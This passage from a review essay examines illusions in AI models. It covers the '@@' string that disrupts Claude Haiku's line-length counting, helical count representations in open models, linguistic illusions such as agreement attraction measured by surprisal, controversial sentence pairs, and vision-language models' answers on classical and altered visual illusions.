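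This is stronger evidence than Cacioli's patching gave for numerical magnitude, because shifting activations along a straight direction would push them off a curved path, while replacing one average with another moves them to a point on that path that the model normally uses.

### The "@@" illusion

To find a stimulus that would disrupt the count, Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline attended instead to "@@". Git, which tracks changes to files, uses "@@" to mark off the line numbers at the start of each block of changes, and code can follow on the same line. In that setting, it may make sense to start counting somewhere other than the newline.

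The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, which is ordinary prose, without changing the length of the line. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the earlier newline. This disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt.

To test whether any odd string would have this effect, they tried 180 two-character strings at the same positions. Half of the strings repeated one character, which made no clear difference. Most strings had a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the most likely next token. Seven had a large effect: "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|", a pair of backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Most of these look like code or delimiters. Across the strings, the effect on the newline's probability correlated with how much the counting heads attended to the string.

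These strings are good controls because they match "@@" in length and position. They rule out the explanation that any meaningless insertion disrupts the line break as much as "@@" does.

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, a task closer to the Müller-Lyer comparison. Inserting "@@" changed the answer, and the effect held when they reversed the order of the options. When the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, Haiku chose the alternative as shorter. It apparently compared only the part after "@@" with the alternative.

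### Did the internal count move?

For the illusion, Gurnee and colleagues report where the heads attended and what Haiku predicted. They had already trained probes that could have measured the internal count with "@@" in the text, but they do not report that measurement, so the evidence that the count changed is indirect.

The fall in the newline's probability does not show whether "@@" changed the measured width of an earlier line or the count for the current line. The diverted attention runs from a newline, so it affects the measurement of a line that has already ended. If that measurement restarts at "@@", the line seems narrower than it is, and Haiku should normally break the next line sooner. A newline would become less likely only if the current line already seemed to be past the limit, where the boundary heads respond less. If the count for the current line restarts instead, the line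 seems to have more room, and the newline's probability should fall.

The strings could also lower the newline's probability without affecting any measurement of length. Code usually breaks lines at the end of a statement instead of at a fixed width, so a string such as "}}" might lead Haiku to predict code and rely less on the width. The same string could draw the counting heads' attention for unrelated reasons, which would produce the correlation that the researchers found. One could test whether the diverted attention causes the effect by leaving "@@" in the text, restoring the heads' original attention weights and checking whether the newline's probability recovers.

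The direct comparison is the best evidence that "@@" affects measured length. Expecting code would not explain why Haiku's answer depended on how much text followed "@@". But Haiku may use different attention heads when it answers an explicit question, so the result does not settle what happened in the line-breaking task.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by measuring a psychometric function, which would plot the probability of a newline against the length of the current line, with and without "@@". If the count restarts at "@@", the curve should shift sideways by the number of characters before the string, and moving "@@" five characters to the right should shift it by five more. If "@@" only makes the count less precise, the curve should become shallower. If it makes Haiku expect code, newlines should become less likely even on lines that are clearly full. For the line-breaking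 task, Gurnee and colleagues report the effect on a single passage, so the size of the illusion in characters is unknown.

### Distraction or a misapplied prior?

Gurnee and colleagues describe the heads as distracted, and suggest that Haiku may be misapplying a learned prior, an expectation from training that "@@" can mark a new starting point. Both descriptions could be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the heads are distracted, we should expect Haiku to make more errors, but we can't tell from this in which direction. If Haiku is misapplying a prior, it should measure from the string onwards, and strings that often mark a new start should have the largest effects.

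The direct comparison supports the first of these predictions, but support for the second is mixed. Apart from "@@", the strings that most plausibly signal a new count are those with a pipe ("|"), since Haiku's boundary mechanism also works when pipes replace newlines as separators. But "}}" normally closes something, and a backtick usually marks code within a line, so neither gives an obvious reason to restart the count. Researchers could check this by measuring how often each string precedes a new count in typical training text, and testing whether that frequency predicts the string's effect better than its general resemblance to code does.

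Some explanations of human illusions also appeal to misapplied assumptions. Gurnee and colleagues call the parallels "suggestive" but write that they are "not claiming any direct analogy" with human visual illusions. That caution seems right, because the resemblance is very general. In both cases, a cue that helps in its usual setting causes an error in another.

### The same count in open models

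Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so other researchers looked for the counting mechanism in open-weight models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (T-Tech, 2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line. They measured how often each model predicted a newline where one was due, and how well a linear probe could read the character count from the layer where it worked best.

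| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer for the probe | R² of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.363 |

Size alone does not explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, especially the amount of wrapped text. A readable count is also not enough for a model to predict newlines well. The probe worked about equally well in both Pythia models, but the larger one predicted newlines almost twice as often where they belonged. The smaller one may be worse at comparing the count with the line width, or at predicting the length of the next word.

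In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the average activations for successive character counts rotated steadily, with a full turn about every 155 characters. Sinii and Balagansky note that this is close to the line width. However, principal component analysis tends to turn any smooth sequence into waves that match the range of the data, so the agreement may come from the analysis. Repeating the experiment with a different line width could rule this out only if the range of counts stayed the same.

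These results are correlational, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on the character count in Llama-3.1-8B. On text wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters, the model's line breaks fell an average of 13.5 characters from the correct position. At layer 5, the average activations for different counts again formed a helix, and three directions captured 96.8% of their variation. Removing these directions sharply increased the error, while removing three random ones had little or no effect.

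Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights to move the activations at layer 5 closer to an ideal helix, without training on the model's line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Copying activations from a different low-dimensional subspace, or from later layers, recovered much of the improvement. The training must therefore have changed something outside the helix that also matters for line breaks, so a probe on the helix might miss part of the effect of an illusion like "@@".

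Todd and colleagues also cite work by Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen on a countdown task that uses similar helical circuitry. If tasks share counting heads, a string that disrupts those heads in one task might also disrupt other tasks. Testing this would help show whether the illusion occurs wherever the mechanism is used.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a different arrangement in Gemma 3 4B when they wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* at widths of 30 to 80 characters. A clear spiral appeared only at layers 18 to 22, much later than in Haiku. In the early layers, the counts formed something closer to a line, compressed at its far end. Yet interventions on the count had stronger effects in layers 0 to 5 than in the layers with the spiral. Cacioli's results for numbers in Llama suggested a similar mismatch between the clearest geometry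 and the strongest effect on the answer. In Gemma, at least, researchers can't determine where to intervene just by finding a clear spiral, so the method that led to "@@" may require more than looking for a helix.

### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's counting features with place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Different place cells cover different stretches of a track, much as the ten features cover different parts of a line. The paper also compares the features for the approaching end of a line with boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall. Both kinds of cell have overlapping ranges, as Haiku's features do.

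Neuroscientists record from individual neurons, whereas Haiku's features come from a dictionary that another network learned, so the division into ten ranges could partly reflect how that dictionary works. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that such dictionaries can divide some parts of a curve too finely and cover others with several redundant features, even when they reconstruct the activations well.

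For character counts, there is some evidence against this worry. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges with dictionaries of different sizes, although some features split according to line width. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features in Gemma with the model's own neurons. Of the eight position features with the cleanest peaks at layer 20, seven each matched a single neuron that responded to similar positions. The tuning of those seven therefore exists in the model itself, which makes the comparison with place cells more literal.

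The widening ranges also resemble those of neurons that respond to number, but in Haiku they could have a simpler cause than efficient coding. The counting heads multiply the number of tokens by an average length, and errors in that estimate can accumulate as a line grows. If this explains the widening, the ranges should depend on the number of tokens as well as characters. A 100-character line of many short tokens should then produce a different spread from one of a few long tokens.

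## What do sentences designed to fool people or divide models reveal?

Gurnee and colleagues arrived at the "@@" illusion by studying a model's circuit. Researchers can also start with sentences known to mislead people, which psycholinguists have collected for decades. A third method, which requires no known illusion, is to have a program search for sentences that two models rank in opposite order and then have people decide which model is right.

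### Five linguistic illusions

A linguistic illusion is a sentence that people regularly accept or misread, although they know enough to see what is wrong with it. A well-known comparative illusion is "More people have been to Russia than I have". It sounds fine, but the first half sets up a comparison between numbers of people, and "I have" does not supply a number. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) argue in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* that people infer a sensible meaning that the speaker probably intended. They estimated how probable such meanings were using language models and human data, and the estimates predicted how strong the illusion was.

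The standard depth-charge sentence is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it to mean that we should never ignore a head injury. But "No head injury is too trivial to be treated" means we should treat even the most trivial one, so the version with "ignored" means we should ignore even the most trivial one.

The word "ever" normally needs a suitably placed negative word, as in "No hunter will ever shoot a bear". In "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear", the "no" is inside a clause about the villagers, so "ever" is ungrammatical. People still tend to accept the sentence when they judge it quickly or read it word by word.

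In agreement attraction, a nearby noun interferes with the match between subject and verb. People read "were" faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", though both are ungrammatical. The plural "cabinets", called the attractor, is the inducer, and the sentence with "cabinet" is the matched control.

The Moses illusion concerns facts instead of grammar. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a variant in which people accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said on the moon because he shares a surname with Neil Armstrong.

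### Measuring an illusion with surprisal

According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), versions of GPT-3 did poorly when asked directly whether sentences were acceptable, and were biased towards "yes". On the same sentences arranged in minimal pairs, which differ in only one respect, language models performed at or near ceiling for most types of sentence. Comparing the sentences in a pair avoids this bias because it works like a forced choice.

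The usual quantity to compare is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word after the words before it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly, so researchers can compare surprisal with human reading times.

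In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) measured agreement attraction in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their regressions give these average surprisals, from which one can calculate the typical odds in favour of the correct verb:

| Beginning of the sentence | "was" | "were" | Odds for "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly … | 5.51 bits | 12.73 bits | 149 to 1 |
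| The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly … | 5.40 bits | 10.36 bits | 31 to 1 |

The odds in the first row are 2 to the power of 12.73 − 5.51. The plural "posters" lowers the surprisal of "were" by about 2.4 bits, which makes the wrong verb about five times as probable. The models still give "was" a much higher probability, so surprisal can reveal an influence too weak to cause many errors in the text a model writes.

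### Syntax and semantics in the early models

Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested four models on 32 sets of sentences for each of three illusions. Each set contained an illusion sentence, an acceptable sentence and one that people clearly reject. They measured either the surprisal of one important word or the perplexity of the whole sentence, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per word. A model showed the illusion if its score for the illusion sentence was significantly lower than its score for the rejected one.

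| Illusion | Models that showed it by surprisal | By perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "Ever" | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-3 | None |
| Depth charge | RoBERTa, GPT-3 | None |
| Comparative | None | BERT, RoBERTa |

Zhang and colleagues tentatively conclude that syntactic illusions affect models more easily than semantic ones. The illusion involving "ever" is syntactic, because whether the word is allowed depends on the position of "no" in the structure of the sentence. The other two are semantic, because they require a reader to work out a complicated meaning.

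But that distinction rests on only three illusions, just one of them syntactic. Some models also showed the "ever" illusion when the misplaced negative was "didn't", "did not" or "never", none of which misleads people. A model could produce this pattern by simply associating negative words with a later "ever", without analyzing syntax.

A missing illusion also doesn't show that a model understood the sentence. The models gave worse scores to plausible sentences of the form "too trivial to not be ignored" than to implausible ones, which suggests that they had trouble with multiple negations. The comparative sentences also lacked a close control. "More teenagers have used Tiktok than I have" differs from "Many teenagers have installed Tiktok more than I have" in several words, any of which could affect perplexity. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible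 and impossible language* (2025) argues more generally that surprisal also reflects word frequency, idiom and plausibility.

### Newer models and comprehension questions

A more direct test is to ask what a sentence means. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) put comprehension questions to people and 31 models in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. After the depth-charge sentence, for example, they asked "Can you ignore head injuries?", and the literal answer is yes. People answered only 28% of the depth-charge questions correctly, compared with 83% for GPT-5, 63% for GPT-4.1 and 33% for an instruction-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters.

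The human score may make the illusion look stronger than it is. Participants saw the sentence one word at a time, two words per second, and failing to answer within five seconds counted as an error. The models' scores are also hard to interpret. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scored 65%, slightly more than GPT-4.1. If "yes" is usually the correct answer, as it is for the head-injury sentence and its control, a model biased towards "yes" would appear to interpret the sentences literally. A model might also answer "no" because ignoring head injuries is bad advice, even if it had interpreted the sentence correctly.

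GPT-5 had more trouble with garden-path sentences, which lead readers to misread them at first. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", for example, people tend to say that the man hunted the deer. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 answered 47% of questions about garden-path sentences correctly, compared with 94% for the study's other structures. High effort raised its average over all the structures from 66% to 89%, but did not help with depth-charge sentences. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that garden paths are harder for models because the reader must discard an interpretation, whereas the other structures mainly strain working memory, and models have more of that than people do.

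Like people, models generally did worse on the difficult sentences than on the controls. The exceptions were very weak models, which fail on both kinds of sentence, and very strong models, which get both right. The same items may therefore reveal nothing about later models.

The length of a model's written reasoning might still show an effect when its answers do not. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote far longer reasoning about comparative illusions than about their controls. However, this could mean that the model noticed the problem with the sentences and was not fooled.

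Some illusions extend over several sentences. "Again" implies that something has happened before, but readers who have lost track of a story may accept the word even when it hasn't. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses stimuli from three human experiments and reports evidence of such illusions in ten models whose training data included Dutch.

### Moses questions and false premises

A wrong answer to a Moses question counts as an illusion only if the person or model knows the relevant fact. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports a multiple-choice experiment with people in which excluding answers from participants who could not recall the right name reduced the strength of the illusion only from 0.54 to 0.52.

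*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* applied a similar check to models, using 50 questions. One asked about the architect of the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong place. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked where the church was. They counted the first answer as an illusion only if the model then gave the correct location. These illusions emerged in large language models but had disappeared by the time of ChatGPT. *MultiHoax* (2025) likewise notes that recent models easily handle older false-premise questions, and calls for subtler ones.

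Subtler questions still cause many errors. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) includes 350 quantum computing questions that contain a false assumption, such as the claim that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems. GPT-5.2 Pro handled 64.9% of them correctly, compared with 81.4% of 350 ordinary open-ended questions. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 65.7% and 79.7% correctly. *RPCBench* (2026) hides flawed premises in requests for recommendations. On average, 11 models detected 52% of these premises, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, detected 60%.

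These results show that models often accept false premises, but not that they overlook errors they could recognise. A model may accept a false premise about Shor's algorithm, for example, because it doesn't know which problems the algorithm solves. The ordinary questions in *Quantum-Audit* are also not matched controls, because they differ from the false-premise questions in more than the premise. There seems to be no published test of the leading 2026 models on the original Moses questions. Well-known questions would make a poor test anyway, because many texts about the illusion explain the trick.

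New test sentences could vary in how strongly they induce the illusion. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) explains that people are less likely to notice the error in a question about Snoopy the dog if it calls him a cat than if it calls him a mouse. With enough substitutes at graded distances from the correct word, researchers could plot a psychometric function for noticing the error, with semantic distance as the stimulus strength.

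In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the term "semantic illusion" more broadly. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. They tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, and those meant to reduce errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

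That difference is useful in practice, but the test does not establish that the model knew the answer. The two models studied most closely answered only 13% and 17% of the paraphrases of a typical semantic illusion correctly. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 79% chance of getting at least one of 30 independent attempts right, so some of these "illusions" may reflect lucky guesses. The definition also does not require an inducer, meaning an identifiable part of the question that causes the error, such as the wrong name in the Moses question.

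Even a true Moses error is weak evidence of what a model is capable of. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues this about riddles that models get wrong, because people who know the story of Moses also miss the error.

### How far does agreement attraction resemble the human effect?

Agreement attraction is the best-studied of these illusions inside models, and its effect on people is unusually specific. In the experiments that von der Malsburg and Padó used for comparison, the attractor reliably affected people only when the subject was singular and the verb was wrongly plural.

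For phrases such as "the slogan on the posters", all 11 models showed the human effect. Nine also showed a smaller effect with plural subjects and wrong verbs, which the human experiments did not find. For relative clauses, such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", no model reproduced the whole human pattern. Ten of the 11 had lower surprisal for a correct plural verb when the other noun was singular, whereas theories of attraction predict higher surprisal or no change. Models can thus show human-like syntactic illusions in one construction and not in another, so the division between syntax and semantics is too simple.

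Training offers a partial explanation. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tracked small Pythia models through training, with ten runs for each size. At first the models almost always preferred "is" to "are", because it is more frequent. After roughly 128 to 512 training steps, they began to match the verb to the nearest noun. With plural attractors, accuracy rose for plural subjects but fell for singular ones. Later it improved for all combinations. The average score hid the fall because accuracy on other sentences was improving.

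Models may show attraction by "posters" because they still tend to follow the nearest noun, and "posters" stands between the subject and the verb. But in the relative clauses, the nearest noun is the subject, "officer", and most models showed some attraction by "marines", so those models must also be using information from further back.

### From attraction to attention heads

Attention is the obvious route for that information, since only attention moves information between positions. Two correlational results support this. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) summarises Ryu and Lewis's finding that attraction was stronger when a model attended more to the attractor relative to the subject. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a model with a single attention head, which learned to track subjects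 and verbs without direct instruction. Measures of difficulty based on that head's attention matched the interference people showed in an experiment.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) ran a causal test on a tiny transformer trained only on subject-verb agreement. In three training runs, blocking the attention link from the subject to the verb in one layer reduced accuracy to about 50%. In a fourth, the researchers had to block the link in both layers to get the same drop. The sentences had no other cues to the verb's number, so the result shows that attention can carry agreement but not that larger models depend on a single link.

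In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found an almost equally compact circuit in Pythia-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. It has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plurals, the head carries the subject's grammatical number to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there adjust the probabilities of the verb forms.

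The agreement gap is the average log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, or by 78%. Replacing them with activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number changed the gap to −2.29, so the wrong verb now had the higher log-probability on average. The circuit had similar effects in relative clauses and in sentences from Wikipedia. Nearly all of the head's influence came from a single direction. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) also describes a head that writes the subject's number along a single direction.

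In Pythia-1B, two other heads carried most of this information early in training, although accuracy was already 99.0%. By the end, accuracy had fallen to 94.8%, and the errors involved nouns of the opposite number. Yao and colleagues suggest that agreement attraction may be the cause. If so, the attractor's number might reach the verb through the same head as the subject's. To test this, one could replace only what the head receives from the attractor and check whether the surprisal of the wrong verb rises to its level in the matched control.

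### Sentences that two models rank in opposite order

Sentences that fool people may not be the best for telling models apart. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) adapted a method from vision science, where researchers had generated images that neural networks classified differently. The study compared nine language models, from tables of two-word and three-word sequences to transformers such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One hundred people saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter.

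On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. Even the table of two-word sequences did quite well. The models usually preferred the same sentence, and when two models agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If they agree on 90% of pairs, their accuracies can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

The researchers therefore looked for controversial pairs, in which two models prefer different sentences. Some came from existing text. For example, GPT-2 preferred "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while ELECTRA, another transformer, preferred the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who saw the pair.

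Other pairs were synthetic. A program started with a natural sentence n and replaced one word at a time to find a new sentence s that would

minimise log P(s | model A), while keeping log P(s | model B) ≥ log P(n | model B)

It changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which was less probable than the original under GPT-2 but not under ELECTRA. It then swapped the models' roles to produce a second sentence, "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

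On natural controversial pairs, GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicted people's choices best and the two-word table worst. On synthetic pairs, both tables and a simple recurrent network predicted those choices correctly far less than 50% of the time. GPT-2 was the only model that did not score significantly below the noise ceiling on these synthetic pairs. The noise ceiling is an estimate of how well one can predict a person's choices from other people's.

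A model's score depends on its opponents. Whichever sentence a person chooses, one of the two models is right and the other wrong, so the models' scores must average 50%, and adding a stronger model would lower the others' scores. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model usually disagrees with people's choices. Golan and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing each synthetic sentence with the natural one it came from. For every model, people preferred the natural sentence, even though the model had rated the synthetic one at least as probable. This shows that all nine models have blind spots. Because the program searched for them, the result doesn't show how often they matter in ordinary text.

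The method should be more useful now, since newer models seem to agree with one another more. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared the passages that models and human readers chose to highlight in 120 web documents. On their scale, agreement was 0.040 between readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Highlighting is a different task from ranking sentences, but if models also agree more when ranking, randomly chosen sentences would be less useful for telling them apart.

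No comparable study of controversial sentences seems to exist for current models. One obstacle is that the search needs the probability of every candidate sentence, which commercial models often do not provide. Another is that most current chatbots have been further trained to follow instructions, so their probabilities no longer estimate how common a sentence is in ordinary text. Researchers could instead search for questions to which two models give opposite answers, and ask people to judge those.

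## Do vision-language models see classical illusions or recognise famous figures?

Golan and colleagues' controversial sentences were new, so no model could have learned people's verdicts on them in training. But the Müller-Lyer lines, like other classical visual illusions, appear in textbooks and all over the web, usually with a note that the two lines look different but are equally long. A vision-language model that calls the lines equal may have compared them, or it may have recognised the figure and recalled the fact. A model that calls one line longer may also be relying on recall, because the same texts explain which line looks longer to people.

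### From illusions to illusion-illusions

Researchers began testing vision-language models on illusions in 2023. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) made 100 images from 16 classic figures and asked four families of open models whether two objects had the same colour or size. They counted an answer only if the model also called the objects the same in a version without the element that causes the illusion. About half of the answers failed this check. Among the rest, physically correct answers outnumbered humanlike ones by more than two to one, though larger models tended to give more humanlike answers.

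*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes edited versions of famous figures in which the correct answer is different. OpenAI's GPT-4V could name all the illusions but often failed on the edited images, apparently because it answered from memory. To try to prevent this, Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues (2024) left out of *IllusionVQA* every image that GPT-4V could already describe correctly. GPT-4V then scored 63%, compared with 91% for people, but the filter exaggerates this gap because it selected images that were hard for GPT-4V in particular. Later collections are larger, such as *IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,051 images, but more images alone can't show whether a model is seeing an illusion or recalling it.

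Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested recall more directly. For each of ten illusions, he made a look-alike that contained no illusion, such as Müller-Lyer arrows with shafts of obviously different lengths. People have no trouble with such pictures. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of them as illusions, reporting, for example, that the two shafts only seemed to differ. When the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion", the models treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions. This second result is weaker evidence of recall because the models may have believed the user. The models also called some of the plain control images illusions. With ten figures and answers scored by hand, the study shows that models make this error, but not how often they make it or how large a difference they will overlook.

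### Graded changes to a famous figure

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on look-alikes that depart from the original illusions by graded amounts. Its test, VI-Probe, uses a program to draw 27 illusions, of which 11 involve size or length, 7 involve colour or brightness and 9 involve orientation. In nearly all the original figures, the correct answer is that the two targets are the same (or that the lines are straight, parallel or aligned). The changed figures keep the inducers, but the targets actually differ, by one of ten amounts. Every figure also has a matched control without inducers.

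Sun and colleagues asked fifteen models two opposite questions about each image, such as whether two lines were the same length and whether their lengths differed. They counted an image as correct only if both answers were right, so a model that always answered "yes" would get every image wrong.

They summarise each model with an illusion multiplier, R. If A is the proportion of images answered correctly,

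R = |A(original) − A(changed)| / (|A(original control) − A(changed control)| + 0.001)

The numerator is the drop in accuracy when an illusion figure is changed so that its targets really differ. The denominator is the same drop for figures without inducers, plus 0.001 to prevent division by zero. GPT-5 was right about 91.7% of the original illusions and 4.5% of the changed ones, a drop of 87.3 percentage points. On the controls, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 52.2%, a drop of 44.3 points. The multiplier is 0.873 / 0.444, or 1.97.

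| Model | Original illusion | Changed illusion | Original control | Changed control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 89.3% | 24.2% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

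Sun and colleagues interpret GPT-5's value, which was well above 1, as a sign that memory overrides vision. They interpret the values near 1 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as competition between memory and vision, and they attribute the values below 1 for all seven Qwen models to weak vision.

### What does the multiplier measure?

The multiplier is too coarse to support such precise diagnoses. Qwen3-VL-32B (0.96) and Claude Opus 4.1 (1.01) have almost the same value but fall on opposite sides of the dividing line at 1. The formula also doesn't record whether a model did better on the original or the changed illusions. GPT-4o-mini answered correctly on 19.8% of the original size illusions and 66.9% of the changed ones, the reverse of GPT-5's pattern, yet its multiplier of 1.15 puts it on the same side of 1 as GPT-5.

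A difference in criterion, meaning how readily a model says "the same", explains much of the table more simply. Suppose a model can't tell whether the targets in an illusion figure differ, and calls them "the same" with some fixed probability q. It will be right about a share q of the originals and 1 − q of the changed figures, so its average accuracy on the two is 50% whatever q is. For 11 of the 15 models, this average was between 46.7% and 48.4%. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same average, 48.1%, and may differ mainly in criterion.

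The Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones, supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.1 was right about all of the originals and none of the changed figures, while Haiku was right about none of the originals and 96% of the changed ones. Sun and colleagues describe Haiku as relying on what it currently sees, but a model that called the circles different in every Ebbinghaus figure would get nearly the same scores. The averages may hide some sensitivity, because a pair of contradictory answers counts as wrong and Haiku contradicted itself fairly often.

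The same 11 models had higher averages on the controls, at 57% to 74%, so they could notice many of the differences when the inducers were absent. This comparison is better evidence that the inducers interfere than the multiplier is. One exception is Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged 99% of the changed Müller-Lyer figures correctly, though it failed on every changed Ebbinghaus figure.

Interference doesn't have to come from memory, because arrowheads and extra circles also clutter the picture. To isolate memory, Sun and colleagues removed the lines from the Müller-Lyer figure, left the arrowheads and asked whether the two lines were equally long. All the OpenAI and Google models answered yes every time. Clutter can't explain this, because there were no lines to compare. But the models had to answer yes or no, and the gaps between the arrowheads were equally long, so yes was a reasonable answer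 if the question was taken to be about the gaps.

### Why would a larger difference be harder to see?

In an ordinary psychometric function, accuracy rises as the difference gets larger. On VI-Probe's changed controls, accuracy fell as the change grew stronger, from about 70% to 25% for GPT-5 and from about 70% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.1. Sun and colleagues treat the change as a kind of noise that makes the picture harder to process. This explanation makes little sense for two plain lines, which should be easier to tell apart when one is much longer.

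A bias towards "the same" could explain the low accuracy on these controls, but a constant bias would not make accuracy fall as the difference between the targets grows. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for older models. When the targets really differed and the figures had no inducers, GPT-4o answered correctly in 52% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 12%, while the majority of human participants was right every time.

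Alternatively, the scale may run backwards for some illusions, so that a "stronger" change leaves the targets more alike. The falling curves would then be ordinary psychometric functions plotted in reverse. Sun and colleagues state that larger values are stronger, but this is hard to check because they give the strength on a common scale for all 27 figures instead of in pixels, degrees or grey levels. Their account of the curves also contains contradictions. They describe the gap between GPT-5's two curves as constant at about 62 points, although one curve falls by 45 points and the other stays between 0% and 5%. They also give Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy on the changed illusions at the greatest strength as 40% in one place and 18% in another.

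This weakens the diagnosis considerably. The multiplier's denominator is supposed to measure ordinary visual difficulty, but until the slope is explained, we can't know what it measures. The shapes of the curves are equally hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues treat GPT-5's flat curve on illusions as a sign of memory and Claude's sloping one as a sign of competition, but there is no normal curve to compare them with. Their comparison with human thresholds, plotted on the same scale, has the same problem.

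The effect of the inducers still holds whichever way the scale runs. Averaged over all strengths, GPT-5 detected the same physical changes in 52% of the controls and 4% of the illusion figures. Plotting each figure separately against the physical difference between its targets would show whether the fall is real.

### Can instructions or better pictures help?

For the size illusions, Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on what they could perceive in the image. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on the changed figures but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can see the differences once the instruction suppresses its memory, but that it switches completely from one mode to the other.

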